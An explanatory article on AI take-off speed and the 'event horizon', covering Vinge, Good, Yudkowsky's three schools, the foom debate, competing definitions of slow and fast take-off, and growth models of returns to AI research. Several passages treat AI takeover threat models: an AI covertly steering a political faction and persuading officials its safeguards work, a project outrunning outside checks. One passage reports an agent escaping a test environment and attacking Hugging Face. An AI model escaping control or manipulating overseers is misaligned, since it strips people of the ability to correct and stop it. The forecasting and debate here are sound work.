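# Take-off speed and the event horizon in discussions of transformative AI

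## What take-off and the event horizon refer to

In discussions of transformative AI, take-off means the transition from AI about as capable as a person to AI far more capable than any person, or to a world that such AI has transformed. Writers disagree about where the transition starts and ends, so they also disagree about what would count as a fast one. The event horizon, a term from the physics of black holes, is a boundary somewhere in this transition. It usually means a prediction horizon, the point past which forecasts do no better than guessing. Some writers use it for a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Others mean a model breakdown, where a trend or theory that worked until then stops applying.

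The two ideas often appear together. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He does not explain in the post which kind of boundary he thought the world had passed.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects, so many cheap systems, none cleverer than a good engineer, might qualify. Superintelligence is a mind, or system of minds, far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The term describes ability, not impact, so a superintelligence that never left its laboratory would not be transformative. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In 2025 Altman saw only a "larval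 version" of it, in which AI tools helped researchers make better AI but did not rewrite their own code unaided.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

For much of their history, both ideas were called the "singularity". The word's first known use about technology is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article for the mathematician, who died in 1957. Ulam, his friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

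Ulam's account of the conversation contains little more than this. He did not make clear which words were his and which were von Neumann's. The sentence follows a mention of von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science. It does not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann was working on a theory of automata towards the end of his life. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function varies so much that it comes arbitrarily close to almost any value. If the two men had that meaning in mind, the phrase may have implied that nobody could extrapolate through the point. Read literally, though, the sentence is about how long the present way of life can last.

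In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine good enough to design a better one, and expected an "explosion" to follow. He gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

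The argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. It doesn't specify how long a machine takes to design its successor, or whether each redesign is harder than the one before. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He was more careful about what would come afterwards. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, developed this aside into a thesis.

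Vinge first published the idea in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. Vinge later called the piece a "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* quotes the piece's central image, which likens the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", which nobody outside can see into. Vinge wrote that after the change, the world would pass far beyond human understanding.

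Vinge (1993) stated the idea more fully ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. AI was one possible route, but he also thought that large computer networks might "wake up", that people might become so closely linked to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or that biologists might improve the human brain. He based these dates mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

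Vinge then made two claims that later writers have had to separate. The first is about speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds running such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, perhaps "in the blink of an eye". The second claim is about foresight. Vinge described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded" and thought that science-fiction writers had felt it first. They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into something unknowable quite soon, "an opaque wall across the future".

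In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved in a database of predictions at Elon University, Vinge went further and called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". The 1993 essay is less strict and contains guesses about life past that point. In it, Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech. He listed human extinction among the possibilities. He also wrote that people have the freedom to set the initial conditions, though the right nudge may not be clear.

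### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007, people used "singularity" for so many views that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose work the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, tried to sort them into three schools. Each school has a core claim and a strong claim that goes much further (Yudkowsky, 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Leading advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
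| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human will make the future different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman one would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
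| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve intelligence can use the gain to improve it again | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability shoots up to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky's sorting is not neutral, since he belongs to one of the schools. It also works better for classifying claims than for classifying people. Vinge's 1993 essay belongs in all three rows because he bases his dates on a hardware trend, quotes Good approvingly on the intelligence explosion, and says that what comes afterward can't be predicted.

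The accelerating change school holds that change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago, yet people expect about as much change ahead as they have seen in their own lives. The school's strong claim is that this acceleration can be used to make forecasts. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used it to predict human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people with computers around 2045. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) traces these dates to a 2005 book. The forum LessWrong lists some of the curves that the school relies on, including internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans.

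Yudkowsky used chess to explain the event horizon. A person could predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, only if they could play at its level. By the same reasoning, nobody could predict what a superhuman mind would do, or therefore what the world would look like once such minds were running it. This is strong unpredictability, the claim that useful knowledge of the world after superintelligence is impossible to get. The core claim is much weaker. A future can be very strange and still have some features that people can work out beforehand.

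Yudkowsky took the arithmetic of the intelligence explosion from nuclear fission. In a lump of uranium, each splitting atom sets off some average number of further splits, and the reaction grows only if that number exceeds one. Suppose that each improvement in an AI leads, on average, to another improvement half its size. The first is followed by a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which adds up to two improvements in all. At an average of 0.9, the total is ten. Above one, the total is infinite, and growth continues until something outside the loop, ultimately physics, stops it. The strong claim is that AI will cross this threshold. Yudkowsky also argued that once machines do the inventing, progress runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. This speed matters as well as the threshold, because a loop with an average of 1.1 and ten years to each round would still explode on paper,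 but people would have decades to observe it.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support each other. If technology accelerates, smarter-than-human minds arrive sooner than intuition suggests. Those minds can then work on making still smarter ones, and this feedback loop further accelerates technology. A world shaped by such minds is also likely to be stranger than one with better gadgets and the same people in charge.

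The strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example was a forecast for the year 2099 based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2007, that gives 46 doublings, or growth of roughly 70 trillion times. The forecast is sound under strong accelerating change, which holds that the curve can be trusted. But if machines smarter than people appear in, say, 2045, the remaining 54 years of the curve describe the work of engineers who are not human. Under the strong event horizon, the forecaster cannot justify any prediction about those years, since that would require outguessing a smarter mind. Under the strong intelligence explosion, progress will outpace the curve, because the curve measured how fast human engineers could work.

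The claim that ability will surge to superintelligence before it meets physical limits also conflicts with the claim that the future is absolutely unpredictable once machines pass human level. The first claim is a prediction about that future, made in outline and with some confidence. If the second were true, nobody could know that the surge would come, or that it would not stop a little above human level. Anyone who wants to keep both ideas has to weaken one of them, most obviously by dropping the word "absolutely" from the second.

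### How fast, and how far ahead

The schools disagree about how fast change comes once AI reaches roughly human level and, separately, about how far past that point anyone can predict. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people were mashing the schools into "Singularity paste", and public discussion in 2026 still mixes the two questions.

In July 2026, days after an AI agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman said in an interview, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasted Altman's gradual version with Kurzweil's, which she described as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. Yudkowsky, however, had placed Kurzweil in the school that thinks the curves make the future predictable. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research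 Group, replied to Altman that the agent had not set its own goals and could not sustain itself, and that OpenAI had been able to shut it down. Jackson was arguing about control, and so about a point of no return, not about how quickly AI is improving or how well anyone can foresee the result.

The 2025 post shows that how fast change comes and how far ahead it can be foreseen are separate questions. Altman wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", on a single smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, yet he found it hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. He still forecast confidently that in the 2030s people will love their families and swim in lakes, and that intelligence and energy will be abundant. The horizon he thought the world had crossed therefore cannot have been one past which nothing is foreseeable. Yudkowsky's strong intelligence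 explosion, by contrast, is a very quick ascent whose destination can at least be named.

A forecaster could know exactly how long take-off will last without knowing what the world will look like afterwards, or know what it will look like without knowing whether it is a year away or thirty. The industrial revolution took more than a century, yet nobody in 1700 could have described the world of 1900. A nuclear war might be over in an afternoon, but the state of the cities afterwards is not hard to describe.

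## Slow, fast, hard and continuous take-off told apart

People can mean very different things by a "slow take-off". One person may mean that governments will have decades to adapt, and another that the world economy will double in four years and then again in one. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, found that people he asked often meant something he had not expected by slow or fast. He collected about a dozen definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020). They differ mostly in whether they measure clock time, economic growth, the gap between the leading project and the rest, or how far events depart from past trends.

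### Clock time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured take-off in clock time, from when a system reaches roughly human level to when it reaches what he called strong superintelligence. He defined this as an intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined, a much higher bar than superintelligence in the usual sense. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, includes an intermediate point at which the system is as capable as all of human civilisation. A fast take-off lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These categories don't cover a take-off of three weeks, though the gap seems to matter little.

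Bostrom cared about how long a take-off lasts because its length limits what people can do. If it takes decades, governments can react and developers can try out slightly stronger systems one at a time, but if it takes an afternoon, people have only the precautions they took beforehand.

The weak part of this definition is its start and end points. Tobias Baumann, who has proposed his own measure, argued that AI will probably surpass people in some domains and not in others, so no single day marks the arrival of human-level AI. Barnett also reports that some writers would rather measure take-off against the work needed to align the systems (make them pursue what people intend) than against time, although this is harder to do.

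In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured take-off from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate all of them. He expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. AI that can do every cognitive task is roughly what Bostrom meant by human level, so Davidson's take-off ends about where Bostrom's begins. They could therefore give different durations without disagreeing about how fast AI will improve.

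### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog they then shared. Their posts and the transcript of a live debate in 2011 make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a hard take-off, in which one AI project quickly outstrips the rest of the world's ability to check it. They disagreed less about the speed of take-off than about whether it would happen within a single project.

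Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse seen in public. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that even with a good main idea, most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

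Yudkowsky thought AI was different because it could redesign the process that improves it. Brains did not redesign the natural selection that produced them, and people invented writing and science with much the same brains as the first farmers. In both cases, the improvements left the process that made them mostly unchanged. An AI that fully understood its own code could change every part of that process, which is why Yudkowsky thought it could cross the threshold in his comparison with nuclear fission.

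Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were "still talking about a local foom", and that keeping security for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of. A two-year take-off is moderate in Bostrom's classification by duration, but it can still be hard if nobody outside the project can stop it.

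Hanson based his expectations on three occasions when, by his count, growth suddenly became much faster and stayed that way: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals. About half of farming's spread came from the original farmers taking new land, and the other half from other people copying them and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from industrializing early but did not take over the world. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson concluded that each transition had spread its gains more equally than the one before, and that this was a useful if weak guide to the next. Dozens of other factors had affected growth without causing a jump, so he doubted that AIs' ability to redesign themselves would cause one.

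When he debated Hanson again in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky replied that AI projects did not behave like parts of an economy. They tended to write their own code and borrow little from each other, so they were more like species, whose members share genes only with each other. This described the field in 2011, and it could stop being true without anyone learning anything about self-improvement. Hanson's evidence is also thin, because he infers a trend from only three events.

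Hanson and Yudkowsky did agree on some things. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in any field pulls ahead of the rest. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It narrows if information leaks, or if rivals share standards or need supplies from one another. Yudkowsky accepted all of these and added others, such as the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Hanson thought a local take-off unlikely but was glad that some people were working on it.

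Hanson thought AI could make the economy double on a timescale of months, as Barnett points out, most likely through software copies of human brains. Calling his view "slow", as people sometimes do, is therefore misleading. Hanson doubted only that one project would get there alone. Eric Drexler, who studies advanced technologies, held a related view, expecting many specialised AI services instead of one system that does everything. He saw self-improvement as a matter of degree, ranging from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself.

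According to the AI safety website AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement by human engineers may produce leaps large enough for a hard take-off before recursive self-improvement gets going. This doesn't change the definition of a hard take-off, which concerns who gets ahead and how quickly, whatever the cause.

### Growth, surprise and the share of the economy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined slow and fast take-off in 2018 in terms that anyone with economic statistics could apply. Take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if no such four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise the test would be trivial, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year interval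 in which it also doubles. If output never doubles within a year, Barnett calls the result "no takeoff". This could happen even if people build superintelligent computers, as long as those computers have little effect on growth.

Christiano's slow take-off would be very fast by historical standards. At growth of 3% a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years, it has to grow by about 19% a year, and in Christiano's scenario even faster growth follows. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls that Christiano once described slow take-off as the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

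The test measures how abruptly growth speeds up, and abrupt changes are rare. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts searched estimates of past output and found only two cases, both around the beginning of farming. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, most likely without having doubled before in as few as 24,000 years, though the records are sparse. The industrial revolution was slow by this standard, because each doubling followed another that had taken no more than four times as long.

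Christiano argued that slow take-off means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, because weaker systems will have transformed the economy before superintelligence arrives. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. The claim holds only if both sides expect superintelligence at the same date, and people who expect a slow take-off usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. Even a "slow" take-off could be steep. The post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous, with each point barely higher than the next, but which nobody would want to ski down.

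Barnett called a take-off "continuous" if powerful AI develops roughly as one would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. This is the opposite of what Katja Grace, who studies sudden jumps in technology, calls a discontinuity: an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would lead one to expect. She measures the size of a discontinuity in years. If an invention improves a machine in one step by as much as 20 years of ordinary progress would have, that is a discontinuity of about 20 years.

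Some readers told Barnett that "gradual" would be a better word than "continuous", since a curve can be mathematically continuous and still rise almost vertically. He also recognized that whether a take-off counts as continuous depends on which past period the forecaster extrapolates from. Technology progressed much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so extending the eighteenth-century trend would have given a badly wrong forecast for the nineteenth, even though no single year brought a leap.

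Baumann proposed measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a large share of the world's economic activity, which avoids having to decide when a system is human-level. He also allowed for measuring this speed in economic or political time instead of calendar time. Economic time runs faster when the economy grows faster, and political time runs faster when society changes faster. Suppose the share run by AI rises from 10% to 90% over ten years. If output grows by 3% a year, the economy does not double even once, so the change is sudden in economic terms. If output doubles every year, the economy doubles ten times, and businesses have far more economic time to adjust.

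### One invented path

Suppose that world output grows by 6%, 12%, 22% and 40% in four successive years and by 100% in the fifth. Starting from 100, it rises to 106, 119, 145, 203 and then 406, so it slightly more than doubles over the first four years and doubles again in the fifth. During the fifth year, one laboratory goes from human-level AI to what Bostrom meant by strong superintelligence in nine months, and by then nobody else can restrain it.

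Christiano would call this take-off slow, because output doubled over four complete years before it doubled in one. Bostrom would call it moderate, because nine months falls within his range for a moderate take-off. Yudkowsky would call it hard, because one project has outstripped everyone else.

If output grows by only 3% in each of the first four years, having grown no faster before that, and everything else stays the same, output reaches 113 after four years and 225 after five. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's labels don't change, because the nine months in the laboratory are the same, but Christiano's changes from slow to fast. The last row of the table assumes that AI is responsible for all growth above 3% a year.

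| | Growth of 6%, 12%, 22%, 40%, then 100% | Growth of 3% for four years, then 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Slow | Fast |
| Bostrom | Moderate | Moderate |
| Yudkowsky | Hard | Hard |
| AI's share of output (Baumann's measure) | 44% after year four, 71% after year five | Zero after year four, nearly half after year five |

Whether either path is continuous depends on the trend. On the second path, year five contains about as much growth as 23 years at the old rate, a large discontinuity by Grace's measure. On the first, the growth rate had been nearly doubling each year. Someone who noticed this at the end of year four might have forecast 70% or 75% growth for year five and been only mildly surprised by the actual 100%. A forecaster who still expected 3% would have been wrong from the first year.

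If the economy stays the same but three rival laboratories, instead of one, reach superintelligence within days of each other and keep one another in check, the take-off is no longer hard. It is still moderate in Bostrom's terms, and Christiano's label does not change either.

### The case for and against output as the measure

Output is an attractive measure because statisticians already track it and it covers the whole economy. Hanson preferred something like it for measuring the total capacity to do things because it seemed the simplest overall metric. Christiano thought it would also be a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He expected that AI would be very powerful before it was incredibly powerful, and that people would use the earlier systems. He argued that anyone able to raise the money for an AI that could take over the world could have raised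 half as much six months earlier for one that merely transforms the world, and made enormous profits in between.

Yudkowsky did not think that almost-finished technology is almost as useful as the finished version. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he observed that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI from raising measured output. He wrote that people can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. Open borders and more housing could greatly raise output today, in his view, but the law forbids them and will also forbid houses built by AI. In his main scenario, output grows by about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. If the AI's own activity afterwards counts as output, this is a fast take-off by Christiano's test, but people could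 not have seen it coming from the output figures.

Kokotajlo's more general objection concerns the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He argues that this might easily come before economic output rises, because the two events may need different abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than human workers, and companies have to design products and build factories. An AI that directs a political faction from behind the scenes could cost a million dollars a day and still be worth it. It might only need to convince those in power that its safeguards work, when plenty of respected people already say so. The point of no return could also come years after growth picks up, so output is a poor guide to its timing.

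Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. He writes that world output did not really pick up until around 1850, but that by 1700 European powers already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little about it. Christiano replied that growth in Europe was already remarkable by 1700, using population as a rough substitute for output. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, while the world's grew by about 0.09% and then 0.18%. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the leading countries is a better measure than the world's, and that the example supported him less than he had thought. He still had a point about timing, since an observer might not have been sure of the change until about 1700, when the conquests were well advanced.

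Kokotajlo would judge take-off speed not by output but by five conditions, calling a take-off slower the more it meets them in the period before the point of no return: people get smaller disasters to learn from, the leading AI systems differ from one another, concern about AI is widespread, progress is spread over many projects, and the world is visibly changing in strange ways. He describes a scenario in which a government puts its computing power into one human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to change the economy much, and output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This take-off is slow by Christiano's definition but fast by Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo accepts that nobody can score his conditions precisely. His definition also gives no rule for weighing them when a take-off meets, say, only three of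 the five.

Economic output can be a misleading measure of AI progress even without a takeover. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. While the AI part is small, even rapid growth in it barely affects the total, so AI may progress steadily for years and show up in output only when it is close to transforming the world.

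Christiano replied with a calculation. He assumed that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that human output stays at 1 while AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rises from 1/81 to 1 and the total rises from about 1.01 to 2. This is slightly less than a doubling, and a little growth in human output would make up the difference. Tripling is therefore roughly the boundary between slow and fast take-off. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the total would first double within a year as AI output went from 0.125 to 1.25, and it would have grown only about 12% over the previous four years. In practice, people and AI may produce more together than they would separately, which in Christiano's view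 makes a slow take-off more likely.

When he proposed his test, Christiano gave a fast take-off about a 30% chance. He later raised this to 40% or 50%, almost all of it for cases near the boundary, and added that the answer may depend on how one values AI's research relative to other output. Prices cause a similar difficulty. If AI makes half of all goods ten thousand times cheaper and the rest only slightly cheaper, measured output may rise little more than if the first half had become only ten times cheaper, because once those goods are ten times cheaper, people already spend nearly all their money on the rest.

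### Agreement on the date, disagreement on the speed

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra uses a measure closer to what AI could physically do. She starts from the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over roughly the past 20 years. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields. The speed of take-off is then the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that the fields make in each calendar year.

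On the fast view that Cotra describes, AI takes over AI research and becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, while physical technology changes little. Technologies that people would have needed centuries to develop then take only months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also has to include the physical work of making chips and everything else that AI runs on. Progress is more gradual, and people see robots and factories change before AI can do all of science, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. A third group expects no take-off and thinks AI will make research modestly faster, or only keep it from slowing down.

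Cotra claims that this number now explains much of the disagreement about AI risk. Ten years ago, people argued about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, was twenty years away or more than a hundred. By early 2026, even many people who did not worry much about catastrophe expected AGI within five or ten years, or thought it had already arrived. Cotra suspects that these people expect AGI soon but any transformation of the physical world much later. This is an impression of the debate, not a survey result, but it would explain why agreement on AGI dates has produced so little agreement on policy.

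The value of a country's six-month lead in AI depends on how fast technology progresses. If its engineers make one and a half years of progress per year, the lead is worth nine months of extra technology. If they make 400 years of progress per year, it is worth two centuries, and the country could probably impose its will on everyone else. The case for slowing AI down also depends on this rate. Cotra would welcome a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200, but someone who expects no take-off sees little to absorb.

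Years of technological progress are harder to measure than economic output because no published index combines advances in fields as different as batteries and spacecraft. But the measure counts a new weapon as soon as engineers can build it, even before it affects the economy. It also needs a starting point, and forecasters choose different ones. Cotra thinks people often use a weakened definition of AGI, especially those who expect it within a year or two. If they start counting from a system that can do most office work but cannot run a laboratory, they will expect a long wait for superintelligence, even if they think the final stage will take only months.

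## The feedback loop that sets the speed

How fast take-off goes depends largely on whether, once AI does the work of improving AI, each improvement makes the next one come sooner or later. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left this open. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much more thinking an AI can do after using some of its thinking to develop better algorithms and faster computers. People had cited human evolution, Moore's law and the record of chess programs as evidence, but they disagreed about how to interpret all three. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its assumptions as a curve of return on investment, so that past observations could refute them. Growth economists already had an equation that could be used for this, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion start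 from it.

### From research effort to growth

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given quantity of computing power can do, and let R be research effort. The economist Charles Jones proposed the basic form of the equation in 1995, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when effort increases. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29%.

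Suppose research effort doubles once and then stays at the new level. The growth rate of software efficiency, A, jumps, then falls as ideas get harder to find, and returns to its original level once A has doubled λ/β times. This ratio is r, the returns to software research. Over a long period of steady growth, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research input doubles.

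If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Better software raises the growth rate by supplying more researchers and lowers it by using up the easier ideas. If r is below 1, the second effect is stronger and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential, and if r is above 1, growth accelerates.

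The nuclear chain reaction in Yudkowsky's comparison also has a threshold at one, but below it the reaction dies out. In the growth equation, software below the threshold keeps improving forever, at a falling percentage rate, because the researchers never stop working.

An example with β = 0.5 and a first doubling of 12 months shows how much r matters. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

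| λ | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.072 | 13.9 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 years | Never |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.933 | 7.5 years | About 15 years |
| 1 | 2 | 0.707 | 3.3 years | About 3.4 years |

The infinities arise because infinitely many shrinking steps can have a finite sum, as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … does. With λ at 0.6, the doublings take 12 months, 11.2, 10.4 and so on. The first ten take half of the 15 years, and the infinitely many that follow take the other half. With λ at 1, software improves a thousandfold in just under 40 months, and all further growth happens in the next 39 days.

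The table also suggests that people can overstate the importance of the threshold. An r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2 have opposite long-run outcomes, but both produce a thousandfold gain. It takes 14 years at 0.8 and seven and a half at 1.2, which is still a large difference. In practice, the difference between an r of 1.2 and an r of 2 is much larger than the difference between 1 and 1.2.

Suppose also that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because people have to train and test each new model. With λ at 1, the first eight doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 and just over 1 month, or about 38 months in total. The ninth would take about three weeks under the formula, but with the limit it takes a month, as does every doubling after it. From then on growth is exponential, at about 4,000-fold a year, and never becomes infinite. In month 41, when the formula without the limit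 reaches infinity, software is about 1,500 times as efficient as at the start.

### Estimating the returns

Measuring r is hard because few fields have good records of both research effort and results. The best data in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research group Epoch AI, come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent amounts of computing time. It measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data favour a value just below the threshold but don't rule out one above it.

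Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. It had only one data point for each field, an average rate of improvement, and it estimated effort by counting the people who published on the subject. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but not clearly above 1 in any of them. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole US economy was about 0.25. Software research seems to have unusually high returns, though probably not high enough to settle the question.

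In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew heavily on Epoch AI's work and argued that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI has fully automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025) extended that paper in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and derived a median r of 1.2 by adjusting Epoch AI's figure for computer vision.

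| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training computer-vision systems | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Systems improve after their main training too, for example through fine-tuning and better prompts | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Hardware stays at one scale, so researchers lose the easy ideas that each new scale opened up | 1.7 |
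| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Each step has a reason, but several of the numbers are guesses, and small changes to them can move r across the threshold. The first adjustment multiplies r by 2. Davidson and Houlden chose this figure as a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With every other step the same, using 1.7 would have made r almost exactly 1, and using 2.5 would have made it 1.5. They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and a probability of about 60% that progress at first accelerates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for three domains of AI software, including language models, and also finds a good chance of accelerating returns, with very large uncertainty.

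In Davidson and Houlden's model, r is less important than the jump in speed when full automation arrives. They imagine replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their median guess is that software progress would become 8 times faster. Software efficiency, which they assume has been doubling every three months, would then double about every 11 days. If every parameter takes its middle value, later feedback shortens that doubling time by little more than a tenth before r falls below 1 and progress starts to slow. The initial jump could happen even if r were below 1 from the start.

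The model also limits how much software can improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after full automation. They began by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10^24 calculations, and they assume that the first AI able to automate AI research needs 10^28 to train, so matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain. They then allowed for AI to learn better than a person, since even an expert spends only part of the day studying relevant material.

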